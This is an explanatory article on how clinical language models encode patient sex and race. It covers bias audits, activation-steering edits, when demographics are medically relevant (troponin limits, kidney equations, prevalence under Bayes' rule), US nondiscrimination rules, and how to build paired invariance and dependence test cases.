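# Editing patient demographics inside clinical language models when sex, race or ancestry may be medically relevant

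## How clinical language models use a patient's sex and race

A clinical language model is a large language model that hospitals or researchers apply to medical text. It represents a patient's sex and race internally as patterns of numbers that can change a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Since about 2025, researchers have tried to locate these patterns and edit them while the model runs, usually hoping to remove bias. This is harder in medicine than in a task like screening job applications, because the right answer may depend on a patient's sex, and occasionally on race or ancestry, so an edit that removes bias can also remove clinically relevant information.

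### Clinical tasks and where the demographics come from

Summarising is the most routine task for a clinical language model. A discharge summary usually contains a "brief hospital course", an account of what happened during the stay. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, distributes a dataset for building tools that write this passage. Models can also estimate a patient's risks from a note. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, gave a model the hospital courses of patients with anxiety and asked whether each was at risk of depression. Models propose diagnoses too. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes a test in which researchers made a male and a female version of 50 real notes and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list candidate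 diagnoses 100 times for each version.

Sometimes a note or form field states the patient's sex or race, and often the model can infer it. Pronouns, titles such as "Mrs." and a history of pregnancy all indicate sex. Race is usually less obvious from the text, but Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from clinical notes even after they had deleted every explicit indicator of it. Human experts could not do this with the same notes. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still perpetuated existing biases in treatment decisions. Deleting the words "Black" and "white" from a record therefore does not keep information about race out of the model, which is one reason to examine the model's internal workings.

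This research needs real clinical notes linked to patient demographics, and much of it uses MIMIC, a set of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that the older release, MIMIC-III, covers over 40,000 patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free text. *M3*, a paper on querying these records in ordinary language, reports that MIMIC-IV covers roughly 364,600 people and 546,000 hospital stays. According to PhysioNet, the companion collection of notes contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients.

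In those notes, three underscores replace names and other identifying details. According to MIT's documentation, patient and admission numbers link each note to the structured tables. Soetan used such links in MIMIC-III to attach race and gender to the notes. Race in these studies is therefore an entry in a hospital table. It is a social category, not a measurement of genetic descent, and it need not appear anywhere in the text. All of the data also come from one hospital, which has its own style of writing notes.

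### What happens when the demographic changes

In the best-known early result, from 2024, Zack and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given disease, leaving it to fill in each patient's sex and race. Ahsan and colleagues report that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients were female, compared with about 66% in reality. For multiple sclerosis, the figure was 96%, compared with about 76% in US studies. GPT-4 also exaggerated the real associations between sarcoidosis and Black patients and between hepatitis B and Asian patients.

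It is less clear how much this reveals about the model's internal estimates of prevalence. Each prompt requested one patient, and the most typical patient with rheumatoid arthritis is a woman. A model that always returned the most typical case would write only women, even if it had accurately estimated that two in three patients are women. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility. It repeats the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Docking and colleagues generated 36,000 vignettes across 18 conditions and counted a condition as misrepresented when a group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-4 had misrepresented gender in 12 conditions, compared with 10 for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. For race, the counts were 12 for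 GPT-4, 14 for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning did not reduce misrepresentation overall, and Docking and colleagues suspect it may have increased it, because in a sample of 20 vignettes DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning used phrases like "more prevalent in" without giving prevalence figures.

Audits are closer to clinical use than vignette writing is. In an audit, researchers present the same case repeatedly, change only the demographic, and compare the outputs. The group gap is the difference in outputs between two such versions. Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest of these audits and published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Triage priority, testing, treatment and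 mental health evaluation sometimes changed when only the background did. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a summary of the same study, adds that the models sent patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation much more often, including where this was not clinically necessary. High-income patients got more CT and MRI scans. Prompting, a simple remedy, reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, so a good part of it remained.

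An audit of newer models, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. The researchers submitted 705 panoramic dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with 12 versions of the prompt, for a total of 25,380 assessments. Ten versions combined five race or ethnicity labels with two sexes, one listed both fields as "Not stated", and one omitted the fields. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the patient's age of 42 and three weeks of intermittent discomfort.

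Race changed the average answers of all three models. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients, by 0.055 of a step on a five-step scale. GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients (0.052 of a step), and Gemini did so for Black patients (0.026). Sex affected Claude's and Gemini's answers but not GPT-5.4's. Because each answer is a whole step, a shift of 0.055 amounts to a net change of one step for about one patient in eighteen. No single dentist would notice a shift that small, but it could affect many patients across a whole health system.

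Even without demographic information, Claude diagnosed deep caries in 82% of the images, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in over 83%. The choice of vendor affected the diagnosis far more than the patient's race did. Saravi and colleagues had no reference diagnosis to compare with, so they describe their result as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias.

Effects were larger in a psychiatric study. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 vignettes, each with a header giving the patient's gender, race and social circumstances. The clinical text below the header did not change with the demographics. They tested ten model configurations, most of them old by the time of publication (including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Half the vignettes described textbook anorexia nervosa, and the models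 diagnosed anorexia in nearly every one, regardless of demographics. The other half were ambiguous, with weight loss and poor appetite but no clear fear of gaining weight. On these, the models diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 29.8% of male and 17.5% of female patients, the reverse of the clinical stereotype of anorexia as a disease of girls.

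Some of the more detailed results look odd. White female patients, for example, received no depression diagnosis in 720 attempts across all ten configurations, and McCalla and colleagues warn that their estimates for particular combinations of gender and race are unstable. They also required a single diagnosis with no hedging, so a slight shift in a model's preference can appear as a complete change of diagnosis. Still, the contrast between the two halves shows that demographics have little effect when the clinical facts settle the question, but even a slight influence can decide the answer when the facts leave it open. Testing a model only on easy cases would therefore make it look fairer than it is.

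A difference in a model's answers between groups is not always a mistake. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven consumer chatbots which of two ten-year-olds, who differed in only one demographic characteristic, was more likely to become obese. The chatbots picked the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them picked the Black or Hispanic child over the white one in most domains. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. Counting changed answers will not settle whether a model should use that fact when "all other conditions are equal", because that is a medical question.

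### What a swap leaves open

This kind of audit establishes cause and effect between input and output. If the diagnosis changes when only the header has changed, the header caused the difference. However, McCalla and colleagues write that the design cannot show why the model responded as it did.

Several mechanisms could produce the same gap between groups. The model might retrieve a learned association between the patient's race and a disease. It might use race early on to interpret an ambiguous symptom, then reach a diagnosis without using race directly. Or it might react to the form of the prompt. GPT-5.4 did this to some extent in the dental audit, where its confidence score differed for 369 images depending on whether the demographic fields read "Not stated" or were missing. A repair for one mechanism might not fix another.

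A gap of zero is just as hard to interpret. The models showed no gap on the textbook anorexia cases but large gaps on the ambiguous ones, so the link between race and depression was presumably present in both and outweighed in the textbook cases. Swapping a label also leaves the rest of a real note unchanged. That text may still point to the patient's original race, as Adam and colleagues' result implies, so the result may reflect both the new label and the old clues. Ahsan and colleagues give both reasons for intervening inside the model, noting that some biases may not show when the prompt states the demographic and that redaction does not reliably hide race.

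Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this problem, because the explanation is also output and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of a few dozen layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

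Layers do not overwrite what came before. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to a token's vector x:

```
x ← x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)
x ← x + MLP(x)
```

Attention moves information between tokens, so a "Mrs." at the top of a note can affect the vector of a word several hundred tokens later. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token separately and adds information associated with it. The vector for "sclerosis" at first encodes little more than the word's identity, then picks up links to neurology, to typical symptoms and, as the vignettes suggest, to women. Ahsan and colleagues searched the MLP layers for gender because earlier research had found that these layers add meaning to tokens in this way.

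After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token. For a yes-or-no question about depression risk, the answer depends on how the logit for "yes" compares with the logit for "no". A patient's sex can therefore change the answer only if information about it travels from wherever the note reveals it to the final token and changes one of these logits more than the other. Researchers can look for that information, and intervene on it, at many points along the way.

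Editing also requires knowing roughly how a model represents a patient's sex as numbers. A common working assumption is that an attribute varies along a direction in the space of possible activations. To estimate the direction for sex, a researcher can run many notes about women and many about men through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for men from the average for women. Scaling the result to length one gives a vector d that points from "male" to "female". For any new activation x, the product d·x then measures how far x lies towards the female end.

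A single line, d, is a hypothesis about how a given model represents a given attribute, and it can be wrong. The attribute may be spread over many tokens and layers, or may need more than one line. The line may also include information other than the attribute. If the notes about women mention pregnancy and those about men mention the prostate, d will contain some obstetrics and some urology.

With a direction in hand, or just a recorded activation, there are three basic edits:

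- Adding: x + αd pushes the activation towards the female end by an amount α (a negative α pushes it the other way).
- Removing: x − (d·x)d deletes the part of the activation that lies along the line and keeps the rest.
- Replacing: the researcher discards x, or a part of it, and puts in the corresponding numbers from another prompt, for instance "The patient is Male".

Changing activations in this way to change the output is called steering. Steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, so the model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the edit stops.

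All three edits require reading and writing a model's activations in the middle of a run. The company that runs a commercial model such as GPT-5.4 or Claude can do this, but its customers receive only text. Ahsan and colleagues therefore could not work on GPT-4, the model in which Zack and colleagues had found the skewed vignettes. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct instead, a small model with downloadable weights. They first confirmed that it had the same fault, as 98% of the sarcoidosis patients in its vignettes were female.

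The evidence is therefore uneven, because the 2025 and 2026 audits deal largely with commercial products, while outside researchers can test edits only on open models. The dental audit also found that the direction of the demographic effects differed between models. An activation direction that works in OLMo can't be carried over directly to GPT-4, which has a different activation space. Epic, a major vendor of health-record software, has built GPT-4 into its platform. A hospital using that platform can reword its prompts, but editing the model's activations would require access to them.

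## Deciding when a demographic should change the answer

Before anyone edits how a model uses sex or race, someone has to decide which answers those attributes should affect. Good care requires some uses of a demographic and rules out others. Doctors and statisticians still dispute a few uses, most of them involving race.

### Uses that good care requires

The clearest cases are anatomical. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the uterus can kill her. A man with the same pain normally does not need one. The need for the test depends on whether the patient can be pregnant, which the sex field in a record usually but not always indicates. *The Power and Limitations of Classification* (Stroumsa et al., 2019) describes a transgender man, listed as male in his record, who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Staff were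 slow to consider pregnancy, and the baby was stillborn.

A model also needs the patient's sex to interpret some laboratory results. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and healthy women have less of it than healthy men. On one widely used high-sensitivity test, the upper limit of normal is 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. A reading of 25 is therefore abnormal for a woman and normal for a man, so a model that ignores sex will misread the result for one of them. An international definition of heart attack from 2018 recommends separate limits for women and men, but European guidelines from 2020 kept a single limit for early diagnosis.

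*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee et al., 2019) covers 48,282 patients in Scotland. After hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test with separate limits for women and men, they identified 42% more women and 6% more men with heart muscle injury. Yet only 15% of the women with injury then had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 34% of the men. Different causes of injury may explain part of that gap, but probably not all. Sex should count when a doctor reads the blood test, but much less when the doctor chooses the treatment. Erasing sex from a model altogether might narrow the treatment gap but bring back the missed diagnoses.

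Ancestry matters for a few drugs. Carbamazepine, a treatment for epilepsy, can cause severe, sometimes fatal skin blistering, mostly in people who carry the immune gene variant HLA-B\*15:02. Under the US label, doctors should test patients for the variant before treatment if their ancestry is from a population where it is common. Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 4,877 people in Taiwan and kept the carriers (7.7%) off the drug. Nobody in the study developed the reaction, although about ten cases would have been expected at past rates.

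The word "Asian" on a form is a crude guide to this risk. More than 15% of people in Thailand and Malaysia carry the variant, but fewer than 1% of people in Japan and Korea do. Ancestry also stops mattering for this purpose once the test result is in the note. Demographics in medicine are often relevant only until someone measures the fact they stand in for.

### Uses that are unjustified

Pain relief is the standard example of an unjustified use of race, because a broken arm does not hurt less in a Black patient. *Ethnicity and Analgesic Practice* (Todd et al., 2000) reviewed the records of patients with broken arms or legs at an Atlanta emergency department. Staff gave painkillers to 74% of the white patients and 57% of the Black patients, although the notes recorded similar complaints of pain. *Racial Bias in Pain Assessment and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoffman et al., 2016) found one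 likely contributor. About half of the white medical students and residents surveyed endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held such beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

Most clinical questions have no such body of research, so researchers ask doctors to judge whether a demographic is relevant. In *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) took 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam that two medical experts had judged independent of the patient's demographics, leaving out topics such as pregnancy and prostate cancer, where demographics do count. They then added details such as "Black" or "bisexual" to the questions and tested two small question-answering systems of the time. The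 added details changed up to 15% of one system's answers and up to 23% of the other's. Replacing "patient" with "person" changed only 2% of each system's answers, so most of the larger shifts came from the demographic details rather than general sensitivity to wording.

A comparison of that kind would have helped *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026). Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 cases across 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic pathway. They asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the five most likely diagnoses in a male and a female version of each case. With randomness set to a medium level, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

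Part of that difference is probably noise. Tsintsiper and colleagues combined ten runs into each list, but they do not report comparing two sets of runs for the same sex. Raising the randomness setting alone reduced the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists from 0.76 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cases may also be less neutral than intended. Even when the first diagnosis and the first tests should be the same for both sexes, the fourth or fifth diagnosis can reasonably differ, because some diseases are more common in one sex.

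### Race in clinical equations

The main dispute is about race in the equations that doctors use to estimate organ function or future risk. In the United States, recent versions of three widely used sets of equations no longer include race but still include sex.

The first estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Inker and colleagues (2021) removed that factor and refitted the equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*:

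```
eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age
       (× 1.012 for women)

Scr = creatinine in mg/dL
κ   = 0.7 for women, 0.9 for men
α   = −0.241 for women, −0.302 for men
```

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.8, the 2009 equation gives 46 if he is Black and 40 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 43 regardless of race, and 32 for a woman with the same age and creatinine. US patients can start to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. The old multiplier raised Black patients' estimates, so they reached that point later. The US transplant network ordered a correction, and by March 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for lost waiting time, according to the Associated Press.

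Removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function (GFR) changed the errors but did not eliminate them. Compared with directly measured GFR, estimates from the 2009 equation were typically 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m² too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for everyone else. Estimates from the 2021 equation, which omits race, are typically 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for others. Black patients with kidney disease are now less likely to miss a referral, but some may get too low a dose of a drug, or none, because the equation underestimates their kidney function. Inker and colleagues improved accuracy and reduced the difference between the groups by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C.

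Lung function equations predict how much air a healthy person of a given age, height and sex can breathe out. Older versions predicted less for Black people, so the same measured lungs looked healthier in a Black patient than in a white one. Bowerman and colleagues (2023) published a single set of reference values in *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*. In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that switching to it would classify 141% more Black Americans and 69% fewer white Americans as having one category of impaired breathing. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

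The 2013 US equations for cardiovascular risk had separate versions for Black and white patients. Khan and colleagues developed the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations with data from more than six million adults. These replace the earlier equations with one version for women and one for men, and add kidney function and, optionally, an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) makes the best-known case against using race in clinical equations. It lists equations from across medicine and argues that many of them steered attention or resources towards white patients. Racial labels group together people with very different ancestries, and developers often gave weak biological explanations for including race, or none. A race adjustment can also build past harm into the definition of normal. If pollution and poverty have reduced the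 average lung capacity of Black Americans, an equation that lowers their expected capacity treats that damage as healthy.

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) use decision theory to argue for including race. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds some threshold, and two racial groups that look identical on every other measure have true risks on opposite sides of it. A doctor who knows only the average risk must treat both groups alike and will be wrong about one, while a doctor who also knows race can be right about both. Extra information that predicts risk therefore never makes the average decision worse, for patients of any race. The argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that only effects on patients' health count.

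Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) analyzed data on 77,836 adults in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. Family history of cancer predicted colorectal cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, plausibly because doctors and families had recorded it less reliably. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race corrected this and put more of them in the high-risk group, so leaving race out for the sake of fairness could reduce their access to screening.

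Including race in a risk prediction may matter less to an individual patient than both sides assume. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots and colleagues (2025) found that including race made predictions of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer more accurate but gave patients only a small average benefit. Most patients are far enough from the treatment threshold that including race does not change the decision. Those whose decision does change are near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal. Including race can have a larger benefit when doctors have to ration treatment.

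Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the data can be trusted, and about wider effects, such as encouraging doctors to see race as biology. Better measurement can sometimes make the dispute unnecessary, as cystatin C does for kidney function. Someone editing a model cannot wait for the whole debate to be settled, but often does not need to. If a hospital has adopted the 2021 kidney equation, the answer to "What is this patient's estimated GFR?" should not change with race. Models can get this wrong because much of their training text predates the change. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions five times each, and every chatbot sometimes gave outdated race-based answers. Where there is no agreed standard, a change in a model's answer in either direction should not count as an error.

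### How far prevalence should move a diagnosis

Many uses of sex and race in diagnosis come down to prevalence, the share of a group that has a disease. Bayes' rule specifies how much weight it deserves. In its simplest form, it uses odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio
```

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose that 3% of one group and 1% of another have a disease, and that a finding has a likelihood ratio of 10 in both. In the first group, the odds of disease before the finding are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.31, or a probability of 24%. The same calculation gives 9% for the second group. A stronger finding, such as a biopsy with a likelihood ratio of 1,000,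 gives 97% and 91%.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Group with 3% prevalence | Group with 1% prevalence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 14.4 |
| 57 | 63.8% | 36.5% | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 91.0% | 5.9 |

In relative terms, the demographic matters most when the other evidence is weak. The first group's probability is three times the second's with no evidence, but only 1.06 times the second's after the biopsy. The difference in percentage points is largest between those extremes, at a likelihood ratio of about 57, where the probability of the diagnosis is close to even. At that ratio, a doctor who treats any condition that is more likely than not would treat the first group but not the second.

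This makes audits harder to interpret. The eating disorder study by McCalla and colleagues found almost no gap between groups on textbook cases and large gaps on ambiguous ones. A model that used prevalence perfectly would show the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not demonstrate bias. The direction of a gap can be more informative. On the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women. Correct use of prevalence would be unlikely to produce that result, because anorexia is several times more common in women.

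The difference in prevalence adds about 1.1 to the first group's log-odds in every row of the table. If a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" were accurate, the difference between their logits would be about 1.1 higher for a patient in the first group than for one in the second, whatever other evidence the two patients share. An edit can therefore target a gap of about 1.1 between the groups, rather than zero.

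However, the target is only as accurate as the prevalence figure. If doctors have long missed a disease in women, the recorded prevalence for women is too low, and a model that uses it will keep missing cases. The figure also has to describe patients like this one. If one group has more lung disease because more of its members smoke, and the note says the patient has never smoked, applying the group's full prevalence would overstate the risk.

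### The same fact in a different task

A differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, should account for how common each disease is in the patient's demographic group. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common among Black Americans than white Americans. If a scan shows swollen lymph nodes in the chest and nothing else is known, it is reasonable to rank sarcoidosis somewhat higher for a Black patient than for a white patient.

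The question "Does this note document sarcoidosis?" is different. Hospitals ask it when they assign billing codes or select patients for a study, and the answer is in the text. Whether the note records a biopsy showing sarcoidosis or never mentions the disease, the patient's race doesn't change the answer. A model that is more likely to output "yes" for Black patients is adding diagnoses that no doctor made. If those entries go into the record, a later model trained on them will also learn an inflated prevalence. An exception is ambiguous text, such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease. A careful reader with no other clue might give the patient's sex a little weight.

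To guide how an edit should treat a disease, the label "sex-dependent" has to apply to the disease and the task together, because different tasks need different standards. Ahsan and colleagues asked for a prediction of whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. Depression is about twice as common in women as in men, so some gap between the predictions for women and men could be correct. When a model invents patients with a given disease for teaching cases, only the share of women across many cases can be right or wrong.

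Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, ignores these distinctions because it requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate in every group. If each group in the earlier example has 100,000 people, 3,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second have the disease. A perfect test would flag exactly those people and fail parity. A model that flagged 2,000 in each group would pass, but it would miss at least 1,000 sick people in the first group and wrongly flag at least 1,000 healthy people in the second. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, noting that parity rules out the perfect predictor when the true rates differ.

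Equal rates of "yes" answers are appropriate when researchers compare two versions of the same cases and the correct answer does not depend on the demographic. Even then, equal rates can hide errors. If changing the patient from male to female turns ten answers from "yes" to "no" and ten others from "no" to "yes", the rates stay equal, but twenty patients get a different answer because of their sex.

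### Asking the model to judge relevance

A hospital could tell a model to use the patient's gender only where clinically relevant. This assumes that the model can judge relevance reliably. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such judgments are. They gave six models 117 diagnostic quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the images described in words. For each case, a model had to choose a diagnosis and state whether the patient's gender was relevant to it. In a separate prompt, they asked whether gender was necessary for the diagnosis.

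Liu and colleagues kept the patients the same and changed the gender assigned to the model itself, asking it to act as a female clinician, a male clinician or a clinician of unspecified gender. This role should not affect whether a patient's gender is relevant. The models were right or wrong on the same cases under all three roles more than 90% of the time, but their judgments of relevance were much less stable. Only GPT-4.1 gave the same judgment of relevance under all three roles in over 90% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 59%. Judgments of necessity were steadier, with most models above 95%.

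Some of the answers also contradicted each other. In infectious disease cases with no assigned gender, GPT-4.1 called the patient's gender relevant in 20% and necessary in 40%, although anything necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it. The breakdowns by specialty use few cases, and these percentages could represent as few as one and two cases out of five. The contrast between diagnosis and relevance is also somewhat exaggerated, because two different wrong diagnoses counted as consistent.

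Liu and colleagues did not check which judgments were clinically right, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would have scored perfectly on consistency. Still, a judgment that changes with an irrelevant detail of the prompt is a weak basis for deciding when to suppress a patient's gender. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that outside researchers can edit, was the least consistent. For now, the decision has to come from clinicians and published evidence.

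### What US law requires

U.S. hospitals also have a legal reason to make this decision. Section 92.210 in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars health programs that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. According to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes formulas, equations and calculators. The rule therefore applies to both a kidney equation and a language model that suggests diagnoses.

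Since May 2025, a rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or the other traits it lists, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The rule neither requires hospitals to remove those inputs nor lists which uses are discriminatory. Whether it covers language models is less clear, since a model may infer race from a note without any input that measures it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

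The rule was still in force in mid-July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation where they defined sex discrimination to include gender identity, but Section 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race and the remaining protections for sex.

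In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. Those regulations had covered discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory intent, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. Bias in a language model is usually unintended. The rule on decision support tools borrows its enforcement procedures from Title VI, but the HHS announcement does not mention that rule, so it is unclear how far the rule's ban on discrimination still covers unintended racial bias.

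Hospitals will also get less information from vendors. In October 2026, ONC, the HHS office that certifies health software, issued *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule that cuts certification requirements and mostly takes effect in late December. The rule eliminates the "model cards" that describe AI decision support tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). A hospital must still try to find out which of its tools use race or sex, but it will have to rely more on its own tests.

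## Building a test that catches both bias and lost clinical information

Once clinicians have decided where a patient's sex or race should affect the model's output, researchers can turn those decisions into a test set. They need this test set before they edit the model, and it has to catch both leftover bias and lost clinical information, because a test built for one will usually miss the other.

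### Writing and labelling the cases

Each test item is a pair of cases that differ only in the patient's demographic. In an invariance item, both cases have the same correct answer, such as the same pain relief for a broken arm whether the patient is Black or white. In a dependence item, the correct answers differ. For example, a troponin of 25 can be abnormal for a woman but normal for a man when the two sexes have separate limits.

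One case can be an invariance item for race and a dependence item for sex. An example is a case based on the 2021 kidney equation, which includes sex but not race. A researcher who has tried to remove race from a model can use such a case to check that the model still takes sex into account.

Clinicians have to assign the labels, because Liu and colleagues found that models' own judgments of relevance are unstable. Items that clinicians or guidelines disagree on belong in a separate contested set, where researchers can report how many answers an edit changes without scoring those answers. Each label also has to specify the task, because a disease such as sarcoidosis can need one label for diagnosis and another for checking records.

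For many dependence items, the label should include the expected size of the difference between answers where good prevalence data exist. The reasoning models that Docking and colleagues tested often got the direction of a real difference right but its size badly wrong. Across 18 conditions, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. A test that checked only the direction would miss much of this exaggeration.

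Researchers can write the cases from scratch or alter real notes. Tsintsiper and colleagues wrote theirs to a fixed template (age and sex, complaint, history, examination, test results), partly so that no model would have seen them in training. *DeVisE* (2025) starts from real hospital notes and changes one demographic or one vital sign at a time, producing 166,731 altered notes, of which only 1,001 change the patient's gender. Real notes are closer to clinical use, but clues to the original demographic can remain after the edit.

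How a case reveals the patient's demographic also matters. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that developers train models to respond carefully to explicit labels such as "Black", so a model might behave differently when only a name suggests the patient's race. They tested both cues and used two names per group, because a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of race from the effect of that particular name.

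### What the medical benchmarks leave out

Most medical bias benchmarks contain only invariance items. In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced one of the largest, now called FairMedQA. They started with 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and removed those that had no patient, needed an image, or had a diagnosis that sex or race might affect, leaving 801. They wrote six versions of each (male and female, white and Black, high-income and low-income), for a total of 4,806.

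The exclusion makes sense for measuring bias, because any remaining difference between groups counts against the model. But it also makes the benchmark unsuitable as the only test of an edit. A researcher could delete everything a model represents about sex, score very well on FairMedQA, and not find out that the model now misreads troponin results.

FairMedQA's gaps also need careful interpretation because its versions differ by more than one word. Language models wrote background descriptions meant to provoke bias, which were tested on GPT-4o-mini, with up to two rewrites for each version. On these questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 14.1 percentage points between male and female patients, compared with 1.5 points on an earlier benchmark that changed only the demographic. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but some of the larger gap may come from the added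 background. Reviewers, two of them with medical training, edited fewer than 100 of the variants. On a later version of the benchmark, twelve models had gaps of 3 to 19 points, according to Young and Matthews.

In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to filter the same 1,273 exam questions. It removed 602 as dependent on gender and 608 as dependent on ethnicity. Few exam questions depend on a patient's ethnicity, so GPT-4 probably discarded many neutral ones. The team had no medical professionals, and they acknowledge that some dependent questions may have stayed in. Still, the discarded questions would be a good place for clinicians to look for dependence items.

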